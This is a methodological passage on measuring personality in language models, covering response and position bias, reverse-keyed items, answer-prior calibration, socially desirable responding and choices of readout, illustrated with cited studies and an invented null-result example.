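Meyer and colleagues define response orthogonality as the proportion of items on which the trait and the response bias push answers in opposite directions. It is zero when every item is keyed in the same direction and highest when half the items are reversed. They measured it for 29 instruments (the five Big Five scales plus 24 questionnaires and behavioural tasks on risk) and compared it with how strongly each instrument's items correlated after reverse-scoring.

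The two had a correlation of −0.95 among models and −0.41 among people. For models, instruments with few or no reversed items had an average correlation between items of 0.61 and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 to 0.96, which most readers would accept as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero, and alpha dropped as low as −0.52 on one behavioural task.

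When all items have the same key, the covariance between any two is the trait variance plus the bias variance, σ_θ² + σ_b². On a balanced scale of n items, after reverse-scoring, the bias adds σ_b² to the covariance of same-key pairs and subtracts it from that of opposite-key pairs, so the average covariance is σ_θ² − σ_b²/(n − 1). If a group of models differs only in bias, their responses will therefore look very consistent on a one-sided scale and slightly less consistent than random responses on a balanced one.

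Low reliability on a balanced scale is better evidence about whether models have a stable trait than high reliability on a one-sided scale, because balancing the scale keeps response bias from being mistaken for a trait. But low reliability shows only that trait differences are small relative to the bias and noise. Since the bias can be very large, a study could miss a modest trait difference.

Response bias also affects behavioural tasks. A model that always picks option B will look risk-seeking if B is always the riskier of two gambles. Meyer and colleagues found more bias on the risk instruments than on the personality scales (0.51 against 0.30 on their measure).

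### Swapping labels and order

Situation-based items like those of Lee and colleagues have no forward or reverse key, but changing the order of the options has the same effect as reversing an item. Suppose an item offers a party or an evening with a book, and the party is listed first, as A, in one version and second, as B, in the other. If the model chooses the party 90% of the time in the first version and 40% in the second, its preference for the party is the average, 65%, and its bias towards the first option is half the difference, 25 percentage points. A model that always answers A chooses the party 100% of the time in the first version and 0% in the second. Its average is 50%, which looks like indifference but is as uninformative as the invented study's 3.0.

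Two versions are enough to balance out the bias, but because A comes first in both, they can't show whether the model favours the letter A or the first position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports this limitation after moving the correct answer through all four positions of a multiple-choice test. Separating label bias from position bias takes two more versions in which the option labelled B comes first. The label bias is then half the gap between the results when the party is labelled A and when it is labelled B, and the position bias is half the gap between the results when the party comes first and when it comes second. With many options, a researcher can randomise labels and positions instead. An unbiased model would then choose every letter and every position equally often, as *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023)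 points out.

For a null result about a trait, whether the design balances the response bias usually matters more than where the bias comes from. Correcting for the answer prior requires the probabilities of the options, which companies that host models rarely provide. *GYROval* (2026) therefore treats reordering the options as the only remedy when a researcher can see only the written answer.

The same method works on rating scales. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the response scale in half of the samples from a small open model, then converted those answers back to the original direction. The two halves still differed by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale, or 0.8 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Averaging the halves removes a constant preference for later options. It doesn't remove a preference for agreeing, because "agree" means the same thing wherever it appears in the list, so the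 questionnaire also needs reverse-keyed items.

Reversing the scale for every item in a run doesn't help either, because a position bias changes direction but still pushes all the items the same way. Meyer and colleagues included this reversal among ten combinations of prompt and readout, and the relationship between keying and reliability persisted in all ten (−0.83 to −0.95). They suggest reversing the scale on only half the items, which could separate a label or position bias from the trait without new items, but they have not tested this.

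A researcher should also measure the bias in the format the study uses. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that gpt-5-mini leaned towards the first-listed option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its answer openly, but towards the last-listed option by 23.3 points in yes/no questions and 12.9 points in forced choices. Using the bias measured in open restatements to correct the yes/no or forced-choice results would have increased the error.

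### When one letter wins every time

A model can choose the same letter in every ordering even when the content of the options affects its answer. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives the example of Phi-3-mini, a small open model, answering a question about the type of energy a radiator gives off. The model chose A in all four orderings, so it was right only when "heat" was option A. In the other three orderings, "heat" received probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, and A received the rest. The model gave the right answer substantial probability wherever it appeared, but A always received more. A study that recorded only the chosen letter would miss any change in the probability of "heat" that left A ahead.

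One popular remedy for response bias is risky for null results. In ability tests, researchers often count a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every rotation. This rule is effective against guessing. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) shows that, with four options, a guess that follows a fixed letter preference is right in all four rotations at most once in 256 times. The equivalent for a personality test would be to keep only the items on which the model chose the same action in every order. But that would discard weak preferences, which averaging over the orders keeps, and a small effect of training is likely to appear in those first.

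Ali's study also shows how far one biased model can distort a comparison. Across 24 models answering 500 questions, the largest pattern beyond overall ability grouped questions by the letter of their correct answer. When Ali moved the options, each question's place in the pattern followed its new letter (correlations of 0.60 to 0.64) and hardly followed the question itself (−0.06 to 0.16). Much of this came from one model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A 81% of the time. Researchers comparing groups of models should therefore repeat the analysis without the most biased models, whether or not they first find a difference.

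### A bias that reversal does not remove

Socially desirable answering is harder to separate from the trait. A model trained to sound friendly may agree with "Make friends easily" and disagree with "Prefer to be alone". These answers match the scoring keys, so the equation counts them as extraversion, as Meyer and colleagues acknowledge. Two models with different dispositions could get the same score because both have learned which answer sounds better.

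*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) tries to prevent this by making the model choose between two equally flattering statements about different traits. In nine models, this format reduced socially desirable answering compared with ordinary agreement scales and could still recover profiles the researchers knew in advance. A study of how training affects extraversion could use such pairs to check a null result from a balanced questionnaire.

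### Does the finding of little trait variance pass these checks?

Meyer and colleagues' result is partly a null, since their models appear to differ very little in any Big Five trait. They have strong evidence that the visible differences between model profiles are mostly response bias. The result holds for all five traits and with the constant responders removed, and the same items work as expected in people.

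The evidence that the models don't differ in the trait is weaker. A bias share of 81–90% leaves 10–19% for the trait, and a small share of a large variance can still be meaningful. Models with a strong bias get trait estimates near the midpoint because their answers have no room to move on the scale, so some of the clustering around 3 could come from the bias itself. The study also has no positive control, a condition in which the researchers know that a model's trait has changed and can check whether the inventory detects the change. The human data can't substitute for a positive control, because they show only that the items work in people.

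Meyer and colleagues go further than this evidence when they conclude that the profiles are artifacts of the instrument and "not properties of the models themselves". But they also report that each model's bias is stable in direction and size within one type of instrument. A stable tendency to agree is a property of the model, even though it isn't a personality. They do warn against concluding too early that models have no dispositions. By the standards for a null result, the evidence that models do not differ in Big Five traits is inconclusive.

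### Differences that remain after removing the bias

*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by the team behind *LLMs Aren't Human*, gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models from 49 families. The team first assessed whether the items made sense for a model. Items adapted for LLMs could pass, but the original human items did not. Differences between models made up only 3% of the total variance in scores, which seems at first to settle the matter in favour of the null.

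That percentage depends on how much everything else varied, so it doesn't show how far apart the models were in scale points. Four of the five traits correlated at 0.92 or higher, which suggests that the inventory was mostly measuring one thing. When Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, the scores had shifted towards socially desirable traits, so the inventory evidently registers some effects of training. But if it mainly registers desirability, and most developers train for that, models could score alike while differing in ways the inventory misses.

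*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* appears to contradict the null result. The researchers gave each model the questionnaires five times in Chinese and five times in English, then trained a classifier to identify the model from its answers. The classifier was right 81–83% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine models. When they trained it on one language and tested it on the other, accuracy was still 73–78%, depending on the direction.

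This is good evidence that models answer questionnaires in recognisable ways, but response bias can also make a model recognisable. A classifier could perfectly distinguish a model that always chooses 2 from one that always chooses 4, although both would score 3.0 on a balanced scale. The study reverse-scored items in the usual way but didn't estimate the bias separately. The pattern of unanswered items alone identified the model 67–78% of the time, so a pattern can identify a model without reflecting a trait.

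*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* comes closer to separating the trait from response bias. About half of its agreement items were reverse-keyed, and the answers produced five factors that reappeared in a different half of the runs. A single general tendency to agree would not easily produce five factors. The high alphas (at least 0.93) are weaker evidence against response bias, because the study aligned items by the sign of their factor loadings rather than by their keys. If a factor consisted only of response bias, forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items would load on it in the same direction, and alpha would still be high.

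The best evidence of real differences between models comes from *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026), whose second author also co-wrote the critical 56-model study. Instead of using personality items, *Machine individuality* had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how concrete, funny or feminine a word is. Five repeats per word produced 74.9 million ratings. The analysis split each rating into an overall average, an effect of the word shared across models, the model's general tendency to rate high or low, an effect specific to that model and word, and noise.

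The particular reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for its association with men or women. When Kriegmair and Wulff simulated data without any such reactions, the same analysis attributed less than 0.033% of the variance to them. The differences are therefore neither noise nor a general lean towards high or low numbers.

The departures from the consensus could still come partly from a tendency to use more or less of the scale, because the analysis removes only a constant lean. A model that keeps all its ratings close to the middle will depart from the consensus on every extreme word, and the analysis will count this as a particular reaction. A further test by Kriegmair and Wulff makes it unlikely that scale use explains all the departures. They predicted each model's departures on one quality from departures on the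 other 13, using either the same model's data or another model's. The model's own data explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance as another model's. If the departures came only from how widely models use the scale, another model's data should have predicted them about as well.

The result shows that models can have stable differences that don't show up in a trait score. The score averages over the questionnaire's items, so two models can react differently to most items and still get the same score. Researchers who find no difference between two scores should therefore compare the answers item by item before they conclude that the models respond alike. The result doesn't show that models differ in extraversion, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences they found predict behaviour outside the rating task.

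## Checking what the model answers without the item

Reverse-keyed items reveal a response bias indirectly, through answers that contradict each other. A researcher can also observe the bias directly by removing only the item from the prompt and recording what the model answers. The resulting distribution over the options is the answer prior. If it matches the distribution with the item present, the item isn't affecting the answer, so the answer contains no information about how the model reacts to that item.

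This check, prior verification, has two parts. The researcher first looks at whether the real item moves the distribution away from the prior, and then at whether the distribution has room to move in the direction the study predicts. (The phrase can also mean checking that training or a prompt induced the trait at all. That is a manipulation check, and it needs different evidence.)

### Recording the answer prior

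The neutral prompt should have the same instructions, persona, options and closing words as the real one. The only change is to replace the item with "N/A", an empty string or a few meaningless words.

If next-token probabilities are available, the researcher reads off the probability of each permitted option, adding together the probabilities of tokens that represent the same option, such as "4" with and without a leading space. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) did this for items with four options, rescaled the four totals to sum to one, and also kept their sum before rescaling. That sum is the valid-option mass, the share of probability that falls on permitted answers. It is especially important for a neutral prompt, because a chat model may start to reply that the statement is missing. If only 3% of the probability falls on the permitted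 options, rescaling still produces an ordinary-looking distribution, but it is a poor guide to how the model answers real items.

In the invented study, both models chose 4 on all ten items. Suppose its authors now record the probabilities, and both models turn out to have the same prior:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item removed (both models) | .05 | .05 | .10 | .70 | .10 |
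| Base model, forward-keyed items | .05 | .05 | .10 | .70 | .10 |
| Fine-tuned model, forward-keyed items | .02 | .03 | .05 | .70 | .20 |

The total variation distance is a simple measure of how far the item moves the answer. It equals ½ Σ |*p*ₖ − *r*ₖ|, where *p*ₖ is the probability of option *k* with the item and *r*ₖ its probability without. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The base model gets 0, so leaving out the items would not have changed its answers. The fine-tuned model gets 0.10.

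The fine-tuned model still prefers 4, but the odds of 4 over 5 have halved, from 7:1 to 3.5:1. A count of chosen options would show no change until the odds fell below 1:1, so the original study could not have detected this shift in the distribution.

### Two ways to correct for the prior

Two papers from 2021 proposed using the prior to correct the answers as well as to check them. The goal in both was to make early models such as GPT-3 more accurate on tasks with right answers.

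Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-3 two labelled film reviews, one negative and one positive, followed by "N/A" in place of a third. With nothing to judge, the model should have split evenly between the labels, but it gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. Their correction, content-free calibration (they call it contextual calibration), works as follows:

1. Put a neutral input where the real one would go, and record the probabilities of the permitted labels, rescaled to sum to one.
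2. Repeat with other neutral inputs and average the results. Zhao and colleagues used "N/A", the empty string and a placeholder for a masked word.
3. Divide each label's probability on a real input by its average probability on the neutral ones.
4. Choose the label with the largest result.

The corrected scores are **Wp** + **b**, where **p** holds the label probabilities for the real input, **W** is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are one over each neutral probability, and **b** is zero. The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

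Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, started from a different problem. Asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water, a model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub". If the listed answer is "Whirlpool bath", it gets a low probability simply because it is a rarer phrase. Holtzman and colleagues therefore scored each answer by how much more probable the question made it:

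score(*y*) = P(*y* | *x*) / P(*y* | *x*_domain)

Here *x* is the full question, and *x*_domain is a short stub that indicates only the type of answer. For example, the stub for "The bar closed because" is "because". The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information between question and answer, within that type of task.

On a questionnaire that offers the same five options every time, both corrections divide by a prior and differ only in what replaces the item. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that the same is true of a family of corrections for two-label tasks. Each predicts the positive label when that label's log-odds exceed a reference point, and they differ only in where that point comes from.

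Holtzman and colleagues also scored the answers with the stub alone, to check whether the question helped. On a yes/no reading test, a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 was right 62.2% of the time without the question and 58.5% with it. A personality study can run the same check by computing trait scores from the prior alone. If those scores are close to the published ones, the published scores are probably weak evidence about the model's personality.

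### What the correction does to the invented null

Dividing the fine-tuned model's probabilities by the prior gives 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. Rescaled to sum to one, these become about .09, .13, .11, .22 and .44, and the most probable option changes from 4 to 5. The base model's corrected distribution is .20 for every option, which means that the item did not change its answer probabilities.

The result looks like an effect of training that the original study missed. Before the researchers can call it extraversion, they need more evidence, including answers to the reverse-keyed items to rule out a stronger tendency to agree with everything.

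Researchers also need to measure the prior separately in each model. Suppose they had measured it only in the base model, and the fine-tuned model's prior was actually .02, .03, .05, .70 and .20. Dividing by that prior would give .20 for every option. The apparent effect would disappear, because training would have changed which numbers the model tends to produce regardless of the item.

The correction also changes the size of the effect. Before correction, the mean answer on forward-keyed items rises from 3.75 to 4.03, a difference of 0.28. After correction, it rises from 3.00 to 3.80, a difference of 0.80. Dividing by the prior changes the scale, so the two differences don't estimate the same quantity. A researcher who decided in advance that a difference of 0.5 would matter on the ordinary scale can't apply that limit to the corrected scores.

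### The choice of neutral prompt

The corrected answer can depend heavily on the neutral prompt. If a different neutral prompt had moved a tenth of the probability in the prior, giving the invented models .05, .05, .10, .60 and .20, the fine-tuned model's quotients for options 4 and 5 would have been 1.17 and 1.0. The top option would then have stayed at 4, restoring the null result.

Zhao and colleagues compared nine neutral inputs, counting their three-way average as one. Correcting with any of them raised accuracy, from 66.5% to between 69.1% and 79.4% on film reviews and from 48.5% to between 57.3% and 66.5% on news topics. They could measure these gains because they knew the right answers. A personality questionnaire has no right answers, so a researcher can't pick the best neutral input by its results. It is safer to choose several in advance and report how much the conclusion depends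 on them.

A prompt without the item can also fail to be neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When both the question and the sentence were "N/A", the model leaned towards saying yes, apparently because the two strings matched. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that content-free calibration assumes a model should give every option the same probability when the input has no content. But on a questionnaire, "neither agree nor disagree" is a sensible answer to a blank statement. If a model favours the midpoint for that reason, dividing its probabilities on real items by those for the blank statement will penalise the midpoint and make the model look more opinionated than it is.

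Rare options are hard to correct even with a good neutral prompt, because dividing by a small prior magnifies any error in it. Suppose a researcher can't see the probabilities and estimates the prior from 100 sampled answers. For an option with a true probability of .70, the standard error is about 7% of that value, but for one with a probability of .05 it is about 44%. If the rarer option turns up twice instead of the expected five times, its corrected score will be 2.5 times too high. An option that never turns up can't be corrected, since its estimated prior is zero. Exact probabilities remove the sampling error, but the prior will still vary from one neutral prompt to another.

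### How the corrections perform on newer models

Recent tests have had mixed results, and they are only indirect evidence about questionnaires because their tasks have correct answers or labels. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) compared three corrections on Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version. On questions with two or three options, content-free calibration usually improved accuracy, by as much as 11.8 percentage points. On four-option knowledge questions, it lowered the base model's accuracy by 9.5 to 14.0 points and made its answers far more lopsided. On the humanities questions, for example, the total variation distance between the model's answers and an even spread rose from 0.125 to 0.534. The instruction-tuned model lost at most 1.7 points, but its answers also became more lopsided. These results are worrying for personality questionnaires, which usually have five options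 or more.

The other two methods changed accuracy on the four-option questions by no more than 0.7 points. Both average each option's log probability over a set of real questions and subtract that average as an estimate of the bias. On a personality questionnaire, this could remove the trait along with the bias, because an extraverted model gives high answers to forward-keyed extraversion items and this raises the average. Bhatt and Ivanova's own method avoids the equivalent problem in knowledge tests by using a set in which each option is correct equally often. For a questionnaire, the nearest substitute is a balanced set of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

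Bhatt and Ivanova also tested whether a correction estimated in one setting works in another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the improvement in both accuracy and bias. Only 10.4% of transfers to a different prompt succeeded, and the rate was the same for transfers to another model of the same family. This is strong evidence against using a base model's prior to correct its fine-tuned version, or reusing a published prior with a new prompt. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that the prior changes with the context even within one task, though estimating it separately for each question takes a lot of computation.

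Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to a questionnaire in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* They had models rate texts on ordered scales, such as 1 for "very negative" to 5 for "very positive". When they reversed the numbering, ten leading models changed between 8.5% and 19.5% of their ratings of film reviews. In follow-up experiments, content-free calibration did not reduce this kind of bias. One possible reason is that the correction assumes a fixed preference for each option, while a model's preference may also depend on the text. Averaging over both orders of the scale doesn't require that assumption.

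The options "Very Accurate" and "Very Inaccurate" begin with the same word, so the probability of the first token can't separate them. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* argues for calibrating the whole label in such cases. Using single letters or digits as answers avoids the problem.

Given this record, the prior is more useful for diagnosis than for producing a final score. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for finding faults in computer systems, found that its models' predictions were extremely lopsided and used content-free calibration to test whether known label biases could explain that. If the correction changes the conclusion of a personality study, the null depends on the model's default answers. That is a reason to doubt the null, but it isn't yet evidence of an effect.

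Correcting for the prior also calls for caution because the prior may contain part of the effect being studied. On a set of easy science questions, where many correct answers were stock phrases, Holtzman and colleagues' correction cut the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Similarly, if training on extraverted dialogue made a model more enthusiastic about everything, the model might become more likely to answer 5 to a blank item, and dividing by the prior would remove that increase. Whether that tendency should count as extraversion is debatable, so a study should report both the raw and corrected results.

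### Removing the person instead of the item

When a model answers as somebody else, the relevant default is often what it would say without any information about that person. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had each model complete a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as each person. They then repeated the questionnaire without the posts. The table gives the mean distance between the model's trait score and the person's own, on a scale from 1 to 5, for some of the combinations they tested.

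| Model and trait | Questionnaire format | With posts | Without posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, openness | One item per prompt | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4, openness | One item per prompt | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4, agreeableness | One item per prompt | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Mistral, extraversion | All items together | 0.88 | 1.32 |
| Llama 3.1, agreeableness | All items together | 0.68 | 1.33 |

Gemma's error on openness was 0.49, compared with 0.68 for the study's main population baseline, a random draw from a large published sample. But Gemma did slightly better without the posts, so its accuracy can't have come from them. The random draw is also a weak baseline. If the users and the reference population had the same normal distribution, always guessing the population mean would give an error about 29% lower than drawing at random.

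Average error was also misleading about which users the models got right. GPT-4's average error on openness was 0.50, but it was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. The median user scored 4.25, so a model that describes everyone as open will be nearly right about most users.

A neutral prompt should remove only the thing whose effect the study claims to measure, but this baseline removed both the posts and the role assigned to the model. When Di Cursi and colleagues supplied posts, they told the model it was a digital twin of the posts' author. Without posts, they asked it to answer about itself. Llama's large improvement on agreeableness could therefore come partly from the role. The researchers could have separated the two effects by keeping the role and supplying a different person's posts.

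### Socially desirable answers and the ceiling

The answer prior can't reveal a tendency to choose the answer that sounds best, because that tendency depends on the item's content and a blank item has none. A model with this tendency may have an unremarkable prior and still react strongly to every item. On extraversion items, it answers 5 to the forward-keyed ones and 1 to the reverse-keyed ones, which gives it the maximum score of 5.0. Fine-tuning it on extraverted dialogue can't raise that score, so a study comparing scores before and after would report a null.

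In this case the item moves the answer but leaves no room for training to move it further. Dividing by the prior doesn't help, because the ceiling is in the answers to the real items. The researcher can see it in the option distribution for each key, where nearly all the probability is at the favourable end.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* measures the tendency by giving the same questionnaire twice, once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to make the best possible impression. Nine models answered as each of 50 artificial personas with known trait levels. For each trait, the study divides the average shift between conditions by the standard deviation of the shifts across personas. It reverses the sign for neuroticism so that a positive value always means a shift toward a more desirable profile.

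On ordinary agreement scales, all 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly in the desirable direction. With pairs of equally flattering statements, only four of the 45 shifts were significant. The other 41 are null results and may include moderate shifts, because with 50 personas and a correction for so many tests, a shift has to reach about half a standard deviation to be significant. The paired format also collected half as many answers (30 against 60), which probably made its scores noisier. The study reports that some models kept a noticeable shift.

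A researcher could run the same comparison on the model under study, without a persona, to see how much room its scores have to move. A large shift towards the desirable end shows that the honest answers were not at the ceiling. A small shift is harder to interpret, because the model may resist the instruction or already be giving its most flattering answers. The option distribution for the honest answers usually shows which one it is. If those answers are at the ceiling, the study needs the paired format or items that fewer models endorse fully.

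### Questionnaires the model has already seen

A model may also have a strong default because its training data included the questionnaire, its scoring rules and descriptions of typical results. It could then reproduce a familiar profile regardless of its own tendencies, and further training might not change that profile. Removing the items would reveal this only if the questionnaire's name remained in the prompt and was enough to produce the profile. Running the neutral prompt with and without the name is a quick way to check whether the name has this effect.

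Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four popular questionnaires covering the Big Five, values, moral foundations and "dark" traits such as narcissism. They report strong contamination, particularly for the Big Five and values questionnaires. The evidence varies a great deal between their tests:

| Test | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Comparison |
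|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an item from its number (similarity to the original) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a generic definition of the trait |
| Fill in an item's missing keyword (success rate) | 0.39 | 0.79 | No uncontaminated baseline |
| Say which trait an item measures (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 by chance for the Big Five |
| Answer so as to obtain a given score (mean error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 by chance on a five-point scale |

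High scores on the last two tests are weak evidence of memorisation. A person who had never seen a personality questionnaire could work out that "Make friends easily" concerns extraversion, and could answer it as an extravert would. The scores show that the models understand the items, which they must do for a questionnaire to work.

Asking a model to reproduce an item from its number is a better test of memorisation, because understanding alone doesn't help much. The average model did no better than a generic definition of the trait would have. GPT-5 did clearly better and also recovered 79% of the missing keywords, so it has probably memorised a good deal of the material. The evidence that the average model memorised the wording is much weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests.

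Han and colleagues did not measure whether familiarity changes a model's trait scores, so it is only a possible explanation for a null result. The invented study could test it by giving both models newly written extraversion items. If the fine-tuned model scored higher than the base model on the new items but not on the published ones, a memorised profile would be a plausible explanation. Differences in wording or desirability between the two sets could produce the same pattern, so the new items should match the published ones on both as closely as possible.

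## Comparing ways of reading the answer

Both models in the invented study chose 4 on every item, but on the forward-keyed items training had moved some probability from the three lowest options to 5. Suppose the authors now record the probabilities for the reverse-keyed items too:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most probable | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, both keyings | .05 | .05 | .10 | .70 | .10 | 4 | 3.75 |
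| Fine-tuned model, forward-keyed | .02 | .03 | .05 | .70 | .20 | 4 | 4.03 |
| Fine-tuned model, reverse-keyed | .10 | .10 | .10 | .65 | .05 | 4 | 3.45 |

The expected value is the average of the options, weighted by their probabilities. The trait estimate (the midpoint plus half the gap between the two keyings) is 3.00 for the base model and 3.29 for the fine-tuned one. The response bias is almost the same in both, 0.75 and 0.74, so a stronger tendency to agree doesn't explain the change. The same probabilities therefore give a null result under one readout and a difference of 0.29 under another.

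### What each readout can miss

| Readout | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable option label | Probabilities, or one written answer at temperature zero | Any shift that leaves the same option on top |
| Expected value over the options | Probabilities of all the options | Changes in spread that leave the mean alone |
| Likelihood of each option's full text | Probabilities of text the researcher supplies | Preferences that common phrasing drowns out |
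| Sampled answers | Written answers only | Small shifts, unless there are many samples |
| Free text coded afterwards | Written answers and a coder | Differences finer than the coding scheme |

The most probable label changes only when a different option becomes the most probable. On the reverse-keyed items, the fine-tuned model still gives option 4 a probability of 65% and the next most probable options 10% each, so the effect of training would have to be far larger to change the label. Reading only the most probable label suits a claim about what a user sees at temperature zero, but is poor at detecting a small effect.

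The kind of label on the answer options also affects the scores. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* crossed 11 open models with different prompts and scoring rules to make 880 "raters", which scored 189 interviews for symptoms of depression. The median AUC was 0.78 when the options were digits and 0.71 when they were letters. (AUC measures how well scores rank one group above another; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Reversing the letters, so that A meant the most frequent symptoms instead of the least, lowered the median to 0.66.

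The expected value registers small shifts without any sampling noise. For that reason, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song et al., 2026) used the probabilities of answer tokens for all its outcomes when testing whether altering models' internal activations changed their risk-taking. But a model that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5 has the same expected value as one that always answers 3.

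The expected value also depends on how concentrated a model's probabilities are. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) found that instruction-tuned Gemma models were overconfident, by 15 and 23 percentage points on a set of decision questions, while the pretrained versions were not. Training that makes a model more confident in general can therefore change its expected values even if its order of preference stays the same.

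Scoring the full text of each option avoids labels, which helps with models that don't reliably answer with a letter when told to. Researchers usually average the log probability per token so that long options aren't penalized for their length. Holtzman and colleagues found that stock phrases still have an advantage.

The same method can score whole replies. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) takes prewritten replies to real user queries, each labeled with the trait or value it expresses, and builds a model's profile from the probability the model assigns to each reply. Comparing these probabilities would mean little if the model would never write any of the prewritten replies, so the study also ranked five of them per query alongside ten that the model had produced.

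Sampling needs no access to probabilities, but it adds noise. If each invented model gives one sampled answer per item, the difference between their trait scores has a standard error of about 0.40, which is larger than the true difference of 0.29. Running the questionnaire twenty times per model reduces the standard error to about 0.09.

Temperature also changes what the samples estimate. At temperature 1, they follow the model's own probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 squares and rescales the next-token probabilities, which makes the most likely option even more likely. This shrinks the expected difference between the invented models from 0.29 to about 0.10, however many samples the researchers draw.

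Sampling can also weaken associations between items. *Probable but Not Valid* read the same probability vectors from 14 models in three ways. Drawing each item's answer independently brought the spread of answers closer to that of humans, but it reduced the match with human item correlations in every model, and by more than half in seven of them. When sampled answers show no association between two scales, sampling noise may be the reason.

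Free text is closest to ordinary chatbot use. The model answers in its own words, and a person or another model then places the answer on the scale. A scheme that codes both "I enjoy parties" and "I live for parties" as 4 will miss a change from one to the other. The coding therefore needs its own check, preferably against ratings by people who don't know which model wrote the text.

### Valid-option mass

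If *P*(*k*) is the probability that the next token begins option *k*, the valid-option mass from the previous section is

M = Σ *P*(*k*)

A token that begins two options counts only once. Rescaling divides each *P*(*k*) by M, so the results sum to one no matter how small M is.

Suppose a model is about to decline a personality item and gives 99.99% of its probability to openings such as "As" and "I". It divides the remaining 0.01% among the five options in the proportions .05, .05, .10, .70 and .10. After rescaling, its answers match the invented base model's. A reader would conclude that it prefers 4, although it would begin its reply with a 4 only about once in 14,000 tries. Software that forces a model to write one of the permitted options has the same weakness, because it always returns an answer and discards the evidence that the model would have written something else.

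*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a prompt where this happened on nearly every item. The prompt quotes a multiple-choice reading question, including its closing instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asks how many of 100 readers would get the question right if they saw only a short note about the passage. The allowed forecasts are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

Many of the models started by answering the quoted question. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability that rounds to 1, and gave the five forecasts a combined probability of about five in a trillion. When allowed to keep writing, it wrote "A" and then, on the next line, "50". The scoring rule missed this forecast because it was applied one step too early.

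Guo and colleagues ran the prompt on seven open models with the same 64 items. They then fixed the prompt by starting the model's reply with an answer stem ("Out of 100 such readers, about") and reading the next token.

| Model | Median mass, original prompt | Items with an answer letter on top | Median mass with the stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 98% | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 95% | >0.999 |
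| Qwen3-14B | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 97% | >0.999 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.0006 | 98% | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.000003 | 47% | 0.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.0001 | 0% | 0.53 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.39 | 72% | 0.89 |

The quoted instruction was the main cause in the Qwen models, where deleting it removed the answer letters completely. The problem in Mistral and Falcon was that their prompts ended without a space, so the models were often about to write one before the number.

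The misplaced readout had produced a false null. On 240 passages per model, Guo and colleagues tested the models' forecasts of whether a reader (the same model, given only the note) would answer correctly. Across the three Qwen models, the average AUC was 0.49 at the original position (95% interval 0.44 to 0.55), from which a researcher would have concluded that the models couldn't forecast at all. With the stem, the average rose to 0.62 (0.56 to 0.67), using the same models, permitted forecasts and rescaling. The improved forecasts were still poor, with a squared error slightly worse than that of always forecasting 50%.

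Low mass on the answer words is a warning that a score may carry no information, but it isn't proof. Guo and colleagues also examined a program that uses the probability of the word "True" to estimate whether a model's own answer is right. In the three Qwen models, "True" and "False" together had a median mass below one in ten million. Yet after rescaling, their relative probabilities still tended to rank right answers above wrong ones, with an average AUC of 0.66 on one test and 0.86 on another. In the forecasting task, the same rescaling left the scores at chance. Only a test with known answers could distinguish these two cases.

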